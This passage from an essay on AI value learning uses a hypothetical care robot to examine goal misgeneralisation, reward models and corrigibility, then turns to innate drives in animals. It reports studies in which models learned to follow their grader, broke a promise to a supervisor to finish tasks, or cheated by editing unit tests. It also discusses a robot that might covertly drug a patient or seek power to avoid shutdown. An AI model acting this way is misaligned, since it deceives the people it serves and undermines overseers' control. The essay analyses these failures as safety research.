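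He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable, because human societies face them too. If he has to choose, he leans towards continued updating, which is how people already live, over locking values in. He hopes that an AI with good values would use foresight to preserve them. It would also help if the AI mainly thought and talked to people at first, postponing some of the changes that new technology brings. But he concedes that philosophical reasoning alone could severely change an AI's concepts.

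His preference for continued updating is closer to LeCun's design than it may appear, since LeCun's critic also keeps learning. The fixed cost keeps the critic from drifting, but nothing protects against errors in the cost itself. If the cost includes a frozen kindness detector, the design also has the problem of changing inputs.

### Small agents and misplaced coins

The classic experiments on misgeneralisation used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs past obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. The reward was fixed, written by hand and correct. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

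Other versions produced similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third agent got points only for opening chests, but after training where keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

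Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic in CoinRun. Across 950 images, its value estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, yet the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

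These agents had no learned detector in their reward, so the experiments cover only the parts that learn from the reward. The agents were also much simpler than the one LeCun proposes, which would look ahead and apply the fixed reward to the states it predicts. If the coin were close enough to appear in a plan, the reward would count it directly. The critic's mistake would matter mainly for outcomes beyond the planning horizon, but for a care robot those include most of what happens to the man.

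Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops this into a method that minimises the agent's worst regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand. An agent that ignores it there loses only 0.01 points on average, so ordinary training hardly penalises the mistake. But the agent's regret in that level is 10, so the new method has to correct it.

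The paper proves that misgeneralisation can survive when training nearly maximises average reward, but not when it nearly minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The method still needs levels in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour. A designer can easily create such a level by moving a coin, but to do the same for kindness, she would have to think of the cases where kindness and its usual signs differ.

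### Siding with the grader

Large language models are now the main subject of such research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue whatever their grader rewards, even against their developers' wishes. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues reward behaves like one that follows its developers' wishes, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the two.

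They started with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. For the other, they reversed the preferences. If R is the share of programs that mostly use single quotation marks, the grader's influence is

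R(grader wants single, leaders want double) − R(grader wants double, leaders want single).

The documents need to include the opposing preference because, in an earlier attempt, they described only one party's preference and models assumed that the others shared it. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested.

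To check the method, they trained three other models: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified the right target, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The grader's influence on coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew during the o3 run. The outcomes of conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the model had to break the promise to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke it.

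| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also studied models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These models had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

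The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training on invented documents may have had side effects. Still, the change between early and late versions is large, and differences in how convincing the documents were can't easily explain it, because both versions were trained on the same ones.

This failure is nearly the opposite of the one in CoinRun, where the agent learned a substitute for a correct reward. More training made this model follow its grader more closely, at the expense of what its developers wanted. A set of unit tests is a fixed, hand-written grader, so using a fixed score doesn't prevent this. By LeCun's standard, a critic succeeds by tracking the fixed cost more and more closely, which is safe only to the extent that the cost is right.

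### What a reward model brings with it

A frozen detector also keeps whatever it learned before training on labeled examples. Byrnes assumes that designers would build the kindness score from a pretrained network, because that is standard practice. Language model developers do the same with reward models, which learn from human comparisons how to score answers.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on language models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 variations and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then used psychologists' word lists to compare two groups of values, agency (individual achievement, with words such as "freedom" and "success")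 and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends").

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In one pair, the same developer had used the same human comparisons for both models, but the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

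The underlying language models already showed the same difference before anyone turned them into reward models. To test whether human judgements could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared between Llama and Gemma. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve much of the original network.

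One-word answers are very different from decisions about someone's care, and nobody has shown that these differences would carry over. If they did, they would matter when choosing whether the old man stays at home, where he is freer, or moves to a care home, where he has more company. Two robots that learned from the same raters could favor different options because their designers had downloaded different base models, and freezing the detectors would make that difference permanent.

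These results also show how large the errors might be, which the dilemma's claim that learned parts "can" fail does not specify. A few misplaced coins corrected much of the error in CoinRun, and more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but in both cases the researchers knew which difference to look for.

### Reading the concepts directly

If designers could read a trained critic well enough, they might not have to solve the two generalisation problems separately. They could check whether the plans it rates highly are the ones they want, even if the reward function is imperfect. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes suggests finding the pattern of activity that represents "human flourishing" in a trained AI and giving that pattern a very high value.

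Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to cheat by persuading itself that people are flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Someone who loves the moon, similarly, wouldn't be satisfied with a paper circle taped to the ceiling. It is harder to know that the pattern stands for human flourishing and not for a person saying the words "human flourishing". The designers would also have to prevent later learning from weakening the link, which brings back the problems of freezing. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about this approach.

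Researchers can already find some learned concepts. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, neither the model's instructions nor its output mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. That drop is good evidence that they had found the right concept, but there is no similar score for checking whether researchers have found the concept of human flourishing.

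### Leventov's controller

Roman Leventov, who commented on Byrnes's reply, proposed changing LeCun's design instead of reading its concepts. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) adds a module called the Altruism Controller (H-JEPA is LeCun's layered world model). The module records how much social terms, such as people's happiness, and instrumental terms, such as battery charge, contribute to each plan. Saving power can reasonably be the main factor in choosing how to move an arm, but a plan for the whole day should depend mostly on social terms. If instrumental terms contribute unusually much to a plan, or the situation is entirely new, the controller makes the robot reconsider at a higher level.

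This would catch a robot that cancelled the man's walk to save its battery. It would miss the heroin drip, because nearly all of that plan's score comes from the social terms, and the controller checks the balance between the terms without checking whether they measure the right things.

Leventov would address that gap by giving the critic more learned components, trained to judge whether a plan is consistent with ethics, psychology, game theory and several other fields as people practise them. He admits that people disagree about these fields, that networks may not be able to learn them by imitation, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

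Leventov answered with a follow-up article, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent…* (2023), in which a language model that is already aligned writes plans, criticises them and improves them. LeCun's agent learns from the final plans, with the rejected drafts as examples of what to avoid. This gives programmers something more definite to build, but the agent would always depend on the language model for its training. The agent's values would be only as good as the language model's, which are also learned.

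### Fixed for five years

In a comment on Byrnes's reply, Leventov also questions the distinction between fixed and learned. He argues that an immutable module is just one that learns very slowly, because engineers revise it between versions. On this view, LeCun's rule means that people should change the cost module rarely and carefully. He thinks the world model's most abstract concepts should also change slowly, so that the detectors and the people who oversee them can keep up. He suggests that these concepts might need to stay much the same for five years at a time.

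This handles the swapped numbers and the split concept of calm better than freezing the detector alone. Engineers would change the concepts and refit the detector together, then test the pair before installing it. The old man's daughter might still rate the wrong things, but reviewers could catch an error before it reached his robot.

Supervised updating slows learning. Byrnes thinks an AI needs to keep learning how the world works to do anything important, and a machine that does original science could hardly go five years without changing its concepts. A care robot needs fewer new concepts. It could learn that the man it cares for now takes his tea without sugar, or that his knee hurts in the mornings, while its basic ideas of tea and pain stay the same. Supervised updating therefore suits the care robot much better than the powerful systems that worry Byrnes most.

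### What separation still gains

Byrnes argues that the cost module is still worth keeping separate from the rest of the robot once it contains a learned detector. Engineers may be unable to read the numbers inside the world model or the critic, but they know where each is stored, what it does and how it changes. They can therefore intervene in ways that a single undivided network doesn't allow.

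They could run the kindness detector on a million clips before installing it, for example. They could also compare the critic's predictions with the costs the robot later records and, after a bad decision, see which term had been decisive. Højmark and colleagues could not examine a separate objective in o3 this way. To study coding style alone, they trained 36 altered copies of each of four versions, 144 in all, and inferred from the copies' behaviour whose preferences had the most influence.

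Separating the objective from the world model can also make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, a better world model may do more harm, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently. The same problem could arise if a team improves the robot's predictions every year but keeps its kindness score frozen.

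A reader of Byrnes's reply objected that the labels "actor" and "critic" may mislead, because the actor might learn values of its own and the critic might do some planning. Byrnes accepted that more exotic failures are possible but was mainly concerned about the ordinary one, in which each part does its job and the result is still harmful. The CoinRun results give the objection some support. Anyone who inspected that critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it ran through every time.

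That agent acted from a trained policy and didn't use its critic while it played. LeCun's robot would use its cost module whenever it planned, so inspecting the module would reveal much more about what the robot would do. The exception is habits, which LeCun lets the robot form from frequent plans and which bypass the cost module. Designers who rely on inspecting the kindness score could require the robot to plan afresh whenever its actions affect the man, and allow habits only for chores such as washing dishes.

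## Can many simple drives add up to rich values?

According to the dilemma's second premise, no combination of guardrails and crude drives adds up to rich values. A designer who distrusts learned detectors can reply that perhaps no single term in the objective has to be rich, because many simple terms that conflict with each other can produce behaviour that none of them describes.

Suppose the care robot has to choose where to stand while the old man reads. One term rewards being near enough to help, another penalises disturbing him, and a third penalises battery use.

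| Place | Near enough to help | Disturbance | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside his chair | 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| In the doorway | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| At the charger in the hall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot stands in the doorway, as a tactful nurse might, although no term in its objective covers tact. LeCun's list of drives relies on effects like this. But the robot would also stand there while a nurse washes the man, because none of the three terms distinguishes washing from reading. Designers could try to fix this by combining the terms differently or adding more.

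### Weighted sums

The robot in the doorway uses a weighted sum, as LeCun's intrinsic cost does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the traditional way to give a system several objectives. Its example is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, rewritten as a sum of three terms. Asimov ranked his laws, with human safety first, but in a sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. Small changes in the weights can also change the outcome. If disturbance counted three times as much, the robot would wait in the hall, where it might not hear the man fall.

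In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested hand-written moral terms, both alone and as part of a sum. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The researchers didn't name the game or its moves in the prompt, to make it harder for the model to repeat something it had learned about the prisoner's dilemma in training.

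The opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's previous move. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five runs for each reward.

| Reward | What it scores | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Duty | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | To keep the rule nearly always, and to cooperate in general |
| Welfare | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
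| Selfish plus duty | Its own points, with the same penalty of 3 | To cooperate about half the time, while mostly keeping the rule |

The last reward works because its penalty for defecting against a player who has just cooperated is larger than the gain from defecting. With the penalty, defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates again, and 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Any penalty above 1 would make defecting the worse move in that round. But a fixed weight works only when the stakes are about the size its designers had in mind. If every payoff were ten times larger, defecting against a cooperator would earn 40 − 3 = 37 instead of 30, and the penalty would be too small.

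Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves. Models trained on duty hardly ever broke their rule. Models trained on welfare almost always cooperated, even in a game where defecting would have earned the players more in total and so scored higher on the welfare formula. They had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the joint total, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the wall.

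*MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the moral strategy generalises. In a harder test, *Pedagogical Games* trained a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and then placed it in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35% after training on public goods games, in which a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

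A few lines of reward code changed behaviour well outside the games they scored. But the code contained no concept of harm, so the model probably learned that concept earlier, from training on human writing. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant and co-authors themselves describe hand-written moral rewards as transparent and cheap but too simple and inflexible to adapt to different users, and suggest combining them with learned reward models.

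### Set points

A weighted sum treats more of a good thing as better, without limit. Bodies work differently, since an animal needs some salt but can die from too much. Biologists call the process of keeping such quantities near a healthy level homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward function. They describe the body as a list of quantities h₁ to h_N, such as temperature and glucose, each with a set point h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

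D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after.

The formula uses n > m > 1 to match how animals behave. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that lacks three units of food and nothing else has a drive of √81 = 9. The first unit of food reduces this to √16 = 4, for a reward of 5. The second unit gives a reward of 3, the third gives 1, and a fourth would take the animal past its set point and give −1. If the animal also lacks three units of water, the first unit of food reduces the drive from 12.7 to 9.8, for a reward of only 2.9. This one formula thus produces diminishing returns, a point at which the animal has had enough, and competition between needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of later work, still defines reward this way and proposes it for autonomous robots.

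The formula also needs a discount factor below 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, an agent that maximises its total reward also minimises its total distance from the set points over time. Without discounting, the rewards and penalties along the way cancel out, and only the first and last states matter. A robot rewarded for reducing the man's distress could then upset him by four units and calm him down again with no net loss of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose 4 units of reward by upsetting him and gain only 3.6 by calming him a step later.

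Set points would improve the learned kindness score from the previous chapter, which gave 39 points to a drugged, grateful man and 17 to a quiet afternoon. Suppose the designers set targets of 3 for interaction, 6 for joy, 7 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, and score each outcome by its total distance from them. The drugged man is 22 points away and the quiet afternoon is 6, so the robot prefers the quiet afternoon. But a smaller dose that left him mildly cheerful and not very talkative could hit every target exactly and beat both. The set points make the robot's plan less extreme, but they still don't measure whether he agreed to the drug.

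Some goods, such as money, have no natural set point. For these, *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) recommends diminishing returns without an upper limit. The square root is a simple example. Giving 10 units of help to the old man and none to his sister, or the reverse, scores √10 ≈ 3.2, while giving each 4 units scores 2 + 2 = 4. The robot therefore picks the equal plan. No weighted sum with positive weights could rank that plan above both one-sided plans.

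Pihlakas also tested whether agents can learn to balance needs. The agents moved around a grid of 25 squares for 400 steps. Pihlakas trained them using three standard learning algorithms, each with three kinds of network, for about a million steps and then tested them on new layouts. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed hand-written rules for what to do.

| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
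|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food level in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, and collect gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| Eat without using up food that regrows | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The trained agents learned to collect food, but when they also had to stop eating in time, they did about as badly as agents that moved at random. The hand-written rules show that good scores were possible, so the fault was probably in the learning, not the objective. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, failed in the same way, though it had only one trial per task.

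In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested language models without a map, so the models only had to choose amounts. Two models generally kept one quantity near its target. With two independent targets, they often began well, then pushed one quantity far too high or stopped correcting the other. They rarely recovered, even though the text showed their reward at every step. In a related task with two open-ended goods, a hint to balance them helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

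Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that developers train these models on linear sums, where pursuing a single objective is often good enough. They haven't tested this explanation, and newer models may do better. LeCun's robot would also have an advantage over both kinds of agent, because it would compute the drive for each state it predicts instead of relying on a learned habit of balancing.

### Rankings

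Designers may want some terms in an objective to take priority over the others, whatever is at stake. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives, aiming to make an agent corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown. From highest to lowest priority, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, saying only true things, avoiding side effects that close off future options, and doing its task.

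The agent still maximises a sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The first four objectives always score between −1 and 1, and the task scores between −B and B. Because every score has a limit, large enough gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a ranking. Besides putting the weights in descending order, Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest side effect the fourth objective can register. If B = 1 and c = ½, the weights 11, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. Suppose the care robot wants a nurse's approval for a new routine, and none of its plans affects the off switch or has side effects.

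| Plan | Waiting | Truth | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly, and the task fails | 11 | 6 | −1 | 16 |
| Lie to get approval, and the task succeeds | 11 | −6 | 1 | 6 |
| Act without asking, and the task succeeds | −11 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, every optimal agent puts waiting for approval, telling the truth and minimizing side effects ahead of the task. If the agent estimates the objectives or plans imperfectly, the bound on its chance of breaking these rules grows in proportion to the errors. Obeying people doesn't guarantee that they benefit, because an overseer who approves everything will also approve harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown.

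The result is much weaker over many rounds, because an agent that disobeys once might put itself in a position to earn more in every later round. If each round's score lies between −M and M, and γ is the discount factor, later rounds can change the total by up to 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Obeying now gains less than 2M. The proof therefore works only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ must be below one half, and the other conditions lower that limit to one third at best. With γ at one third, a reward three steps away counts for only 1/27 of its value, which is far too short-sighted for a robot that has to plan a day's care. At γ = 0.9, later rounds could matter nine times as much as the present one.

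For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping (capping the size of) the rewards. But using the same cap in every round would reduce the gain from obeying now as well as the later gains. Designers would have to cap the later rewards more tightly, and Nayebi doesn't work out how to do this.

People write the ranking by hand, but most of what it ranks needs a learned detector. In the proof, a table specifies which situations make each sentence true. For real systems, Nayebi proposes estimating truthfulness with a fact-checking system and task success with an ordinary reward model trained on feedback. He says the remaining problem is the usual one of collecting good data and generalising from it. Designers hoped to avoid that problem by fixing the objective.

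The ranking would stop the robot from hiding the tablet in the porridge without approval. But if the man's daughter oversees the robot and agrees to the plan, his refusal doesn't affect any of the five objectives. The rule about truth doesn't protect him either, since the robot can say nothing. Nayebi notes that even a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the side-effect objective to cover such cases. But one crushed tablet may close off too few options to affect that objective.

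### Drives that reward control

In his reply to LeCun, Byrnes points out that simple drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity can lead the robot to act against the people around it. If the robot predicts that people might not charge it, it can reduce its expected hunger by charming them, or by moving somewhere it can charge itself without permission. Pain gives it a reason to gain power over anyone who might damage it, and curiosity gives it a reason to get away from anyone who would keep it in a dull flat. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It arises because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more control and no risk of shutdown.

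Byrnes argues that leaving out these three drives may not solve the problem, because an AI may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. He also argues that treating the AI well may not be enough. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues, but they usually have kindness and respect for norms as well. A sociopath has the same three drives but may return kindness only while it is useful.

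Set points offer some protection against extreme actions. Pihlakas argues that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for such actions by lowering the stakes. A robot with a full battery gains nothing from a second one today, but it may still gain from securing tomorrow's charge. Suppose that on 5% of days nobody charges the robot, and that each day with a flat battery loses it 10 points. The expected loss is 0.5 points a day, or 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points in total with a daily discount factor of 0.99. The robot would therefore accept up to 50 points in penalties for a hidden charger that removed the risk. Designers can set a penalty above that limit, provided they have thought of hidden chargers.

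Byrnes also doubts that social drives would reliably win against selfish ones. Most people have both, and are sometimes kind and sometimes put themselves first at others' expense. A ranking addresses this problem better than a weighted sum, because designers can rank a working off switch above a full battery before any conflict arises. But the ranking holds only while the weights stay far enough apart, and LeCun lets the configurator change them, so designers would have to fix the gaps between the weights as well as the terms. In the example above, halving the weight on side effects from 5 to 2.5 would put it below the 4 that the proof requires.

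### What no term detects

Weighted sums, set points and rankings all calculate a total from the outputs of the separate terms:

total = F(IC₁(s), IC₂(s), …, ICₖ(s)).

Two situations that produce the same output from every term get the same total, whatever F is. Suppose the man sleeps through one afternoon because he asked for a sedative, and through another because the robot secretly gave him one. If the terms measure only his pulse, his expression and the battery level, no choice of weights, set points or ranks will make the second afternoon score worse.

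Pihlakas's last task, in which food regrows, gives a small example of the same gap. The hand-written rules handled hunger well but included nothing about letting food regrow. They scored lower than random moves because an agent moving at random took longer to find the food, which gave it time to spread.

A new term can fill such a gap if it brings in new information. For example, a sensor on the bathroom door would keep the robot out of the doorway while the nurse washes the man. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* describes a more ambitious example: simulated agents that each try to keep their own bodies in balance. In one version, an agent can observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affects its own, which gives it a reason to help. That connection is simple to write, and it gives the agent a concern beyond its own hunger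 and pain. But the simulation already stores the partner's state as numbers, whereas the robot would have to infer most of the old man's needs from how he looks and what he says.

Many crude terms together can carry a lot of information. Thirty yes-or-no readings have over a billion possible combinations, and the pixels in a photograph can show a humiliated face even though each records only colour and brightness. So the second premise is too strong, because some function of enough simple readings could track a rich value.

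That function would have to be far more complicated than a sum, a distance or a ranking, each of which fits on one line. Writing a formula that recognises humiliation from raw readings would be about as hard as writing one that recognises cats, and training a network to do it would reintroduce the learned detector. The combinations that people can write and check mostly improve trade-offs between things the terms already measure. This helps because bad trade-offs cause many failures, but it doesn't add a missing concept such as consent.

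Prediction can make up for some of the missing terms. LeCun's cost module also scores the states that the robot expects to follow, so a deception that no term detects now may still raise the predicted cost of later states. If the man is likely to taste the tablet, get angry and stop eating, the robot has a reason not to hide it, even without a term for honesty. A more accurate world model would predict more of these consequences, but it would also help the robot work out how finely to grind the tablet so that the man never notices.

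## How can a crude inborn signal teach a rich concept?

Sums, set points and rankings use crude terms as the score, so they leave out whatever no term detects. But a crude term can also provide labels for learning. Suppose the care robot has a fixed detector that fires when something drops fast and lands with a thump. A learned part of the robot could use those moments as examples and learn what goes with them, such as a loose rug, an unsteady step or a cry. This is bootstrapping, in which a few simple fixed signals train parts that come to represent much richer concepts. The best evidence that it can work comes from animals, which start life with simple inborn reactions and learn the rest.

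### What a genome can't specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. *Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a full list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. In contrast, the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, far more than the 90,000 needed at most for a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons.

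Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Inborn skills are still possible, because short rules can produce a capable network. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the 600,000 connection strengths of a larger one. The larger network then recognized handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network.

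In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines designers who want an AI to value trees. They could write a formula that counts the trees in the AI's world model, but before training they can't know which part of the model will represent trees. Turner thinks evolution had the same problem with death. Each brain forms the concept of death during its own lifetime, in a place that can't be predicted, so genes can't wire it directly to fear. He says the same about thoughts of family, of someone's higher status or of being scammed, and concludes that simpler inborn machinery must produce most human values through learning.

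One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that people born blind still care about others, even though their brains develop very different functional areas. He estimates about a 3% chance that genes directly access several such concepts. But he makes an exception for the senses. The eye's nerve cells are in predictable places, so genes can build a circuit that responds to simple patterns there.

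Steven Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he describes what a person has learned as a huge unlabelled data structure, and something must connect the right entries to inborn reactions. Choosing one entry out of a million takes only 20 bits (2²⁰ is about a million) if the entries are numbered, but no numbered list exists at birth. A crude detector can instead pick out an entry by firing when that entry is active.

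A reader of Turner's essay called this "proxy matching". The inborn circuit needs to match its target only roughly, during an early period, as long as it matches everything else less well. The reader's main example was imprinting. Turner answered that imprinting starts from things the senses can detect, so it doesn't explain how genes could pick out a thought such as "this person is cheating me". This does limit the example, but imprinting still shows how much a sensory signal can teach.

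### A chick and its mother

Soon after hatching, a chick approaches a conspicuous object, learns what it looks like, and from then on prefers to follow it. The object is usually its mother. Douglas Spalding first described this behaviour and Konrad Lorenz made it famous, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that fifteen minutes of looking at the object can be enough for a chick to form this preference.

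Part of the preference is inborn. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews experiments in which chicks with no visual experience approached a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Researchers took the stuffed fowl apart and traced the attraction to the head and neck, and later work narrowed it to the arrangement of eyes and mouth. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* notes that the early evidence for the head's role was mostly indirect. For example, chicks showed no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box.

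Lesion experiments in chicks suggest that the inborn preference and the learned one are separate. When researchers destroyed a forebrain region that imprinting depends on, chicks trained on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, while chicks trained on the stuffed fowl lost only part of theirs.

Learning then produces something richer than the pattern that started it. In one experiment, after 15 minutes with an object of one colour, chicks worked a pedal to see another colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. McCabe suggests that a brief preference for slight novelty helps a chick see its mother from several sides. Chicks also tend to group views seen in quick succession. They come to recognise one particular hen from many angles, though her appearance is not encoded in their genes.

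Byrnes sketches an algorithm for imprinting in geese. When a simple inborn image processor detects something mother-like, it sends a training signal to a learned part, which adjusts to give a high score to whatever is in view. About 16 hours after hatching, the signal stops permanently. From then on, the score rewards the gosling for staying close to the imprinted object. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits. At least the permanent stop looks too simple for chicks. McCabe describes chicks that first preferred a green or blue ball and switched to the other colour after long exposure to it. In a similar experiment, the first preference came back after three days of isolation.

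### Newborns and faces

Human newborns look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at the same blobs upside down. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this with two processes. Conspec, which is inborn, detects the rough layout of a face and draws the baby's gaze to it. Conlern learns about faces from what the baby then sees. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* places Conspec below the cortex and the learning process within it.

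Conspec can be very crude because it only has to keep faces in the baby's view, not tell one person from another. It determines what the baby will learn from, whereas in imprinting, as Byrnes describes it, the inborn signal labels what the chick sees.

Researchers disagree about how specific the inborn part is. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns also prefer geometric patterns with more elements at the top, and that by three months only the preference for faces remains. But *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) cites brain recordings from newborns and experiments with chicks that found no general preference for top-heavy patterns. In another theory, the visual system starts with a map of the visual field, and faces happen to suit the part of the map for the centre of vision. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that this part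 may have evolved its properties because faces matter.

Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces have given conflicting results. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, cites a study in which such monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw them. In a later study, the monkeys took no interest in faces and didn't develop the usual face areas in the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that the long deprivation may have caused abnormal development, or that an inborn detector may lie outside the cortex.

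It is also uncertain how much each brain region contributes. Human babies one to four days old show face-selective responses that seem to come partly from the cortex, though the cortex could be receiving these signals from deeper regions. The clearest evidence for an inborn detector comes from chicks that had never seen a face. In these chicks, Kobylkov and Vallortigara's group recorded neurons that responded strongly to a simple face-like pattern and much less when the pattern was upside down or asymmetric.

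The case for bootstrapping doesn't depend on which side is right about what newborns prefer. If they simply prefer top-heavy shapes, then an even cruder signal is enough to start them learning about faces.

### Learning hands from movers

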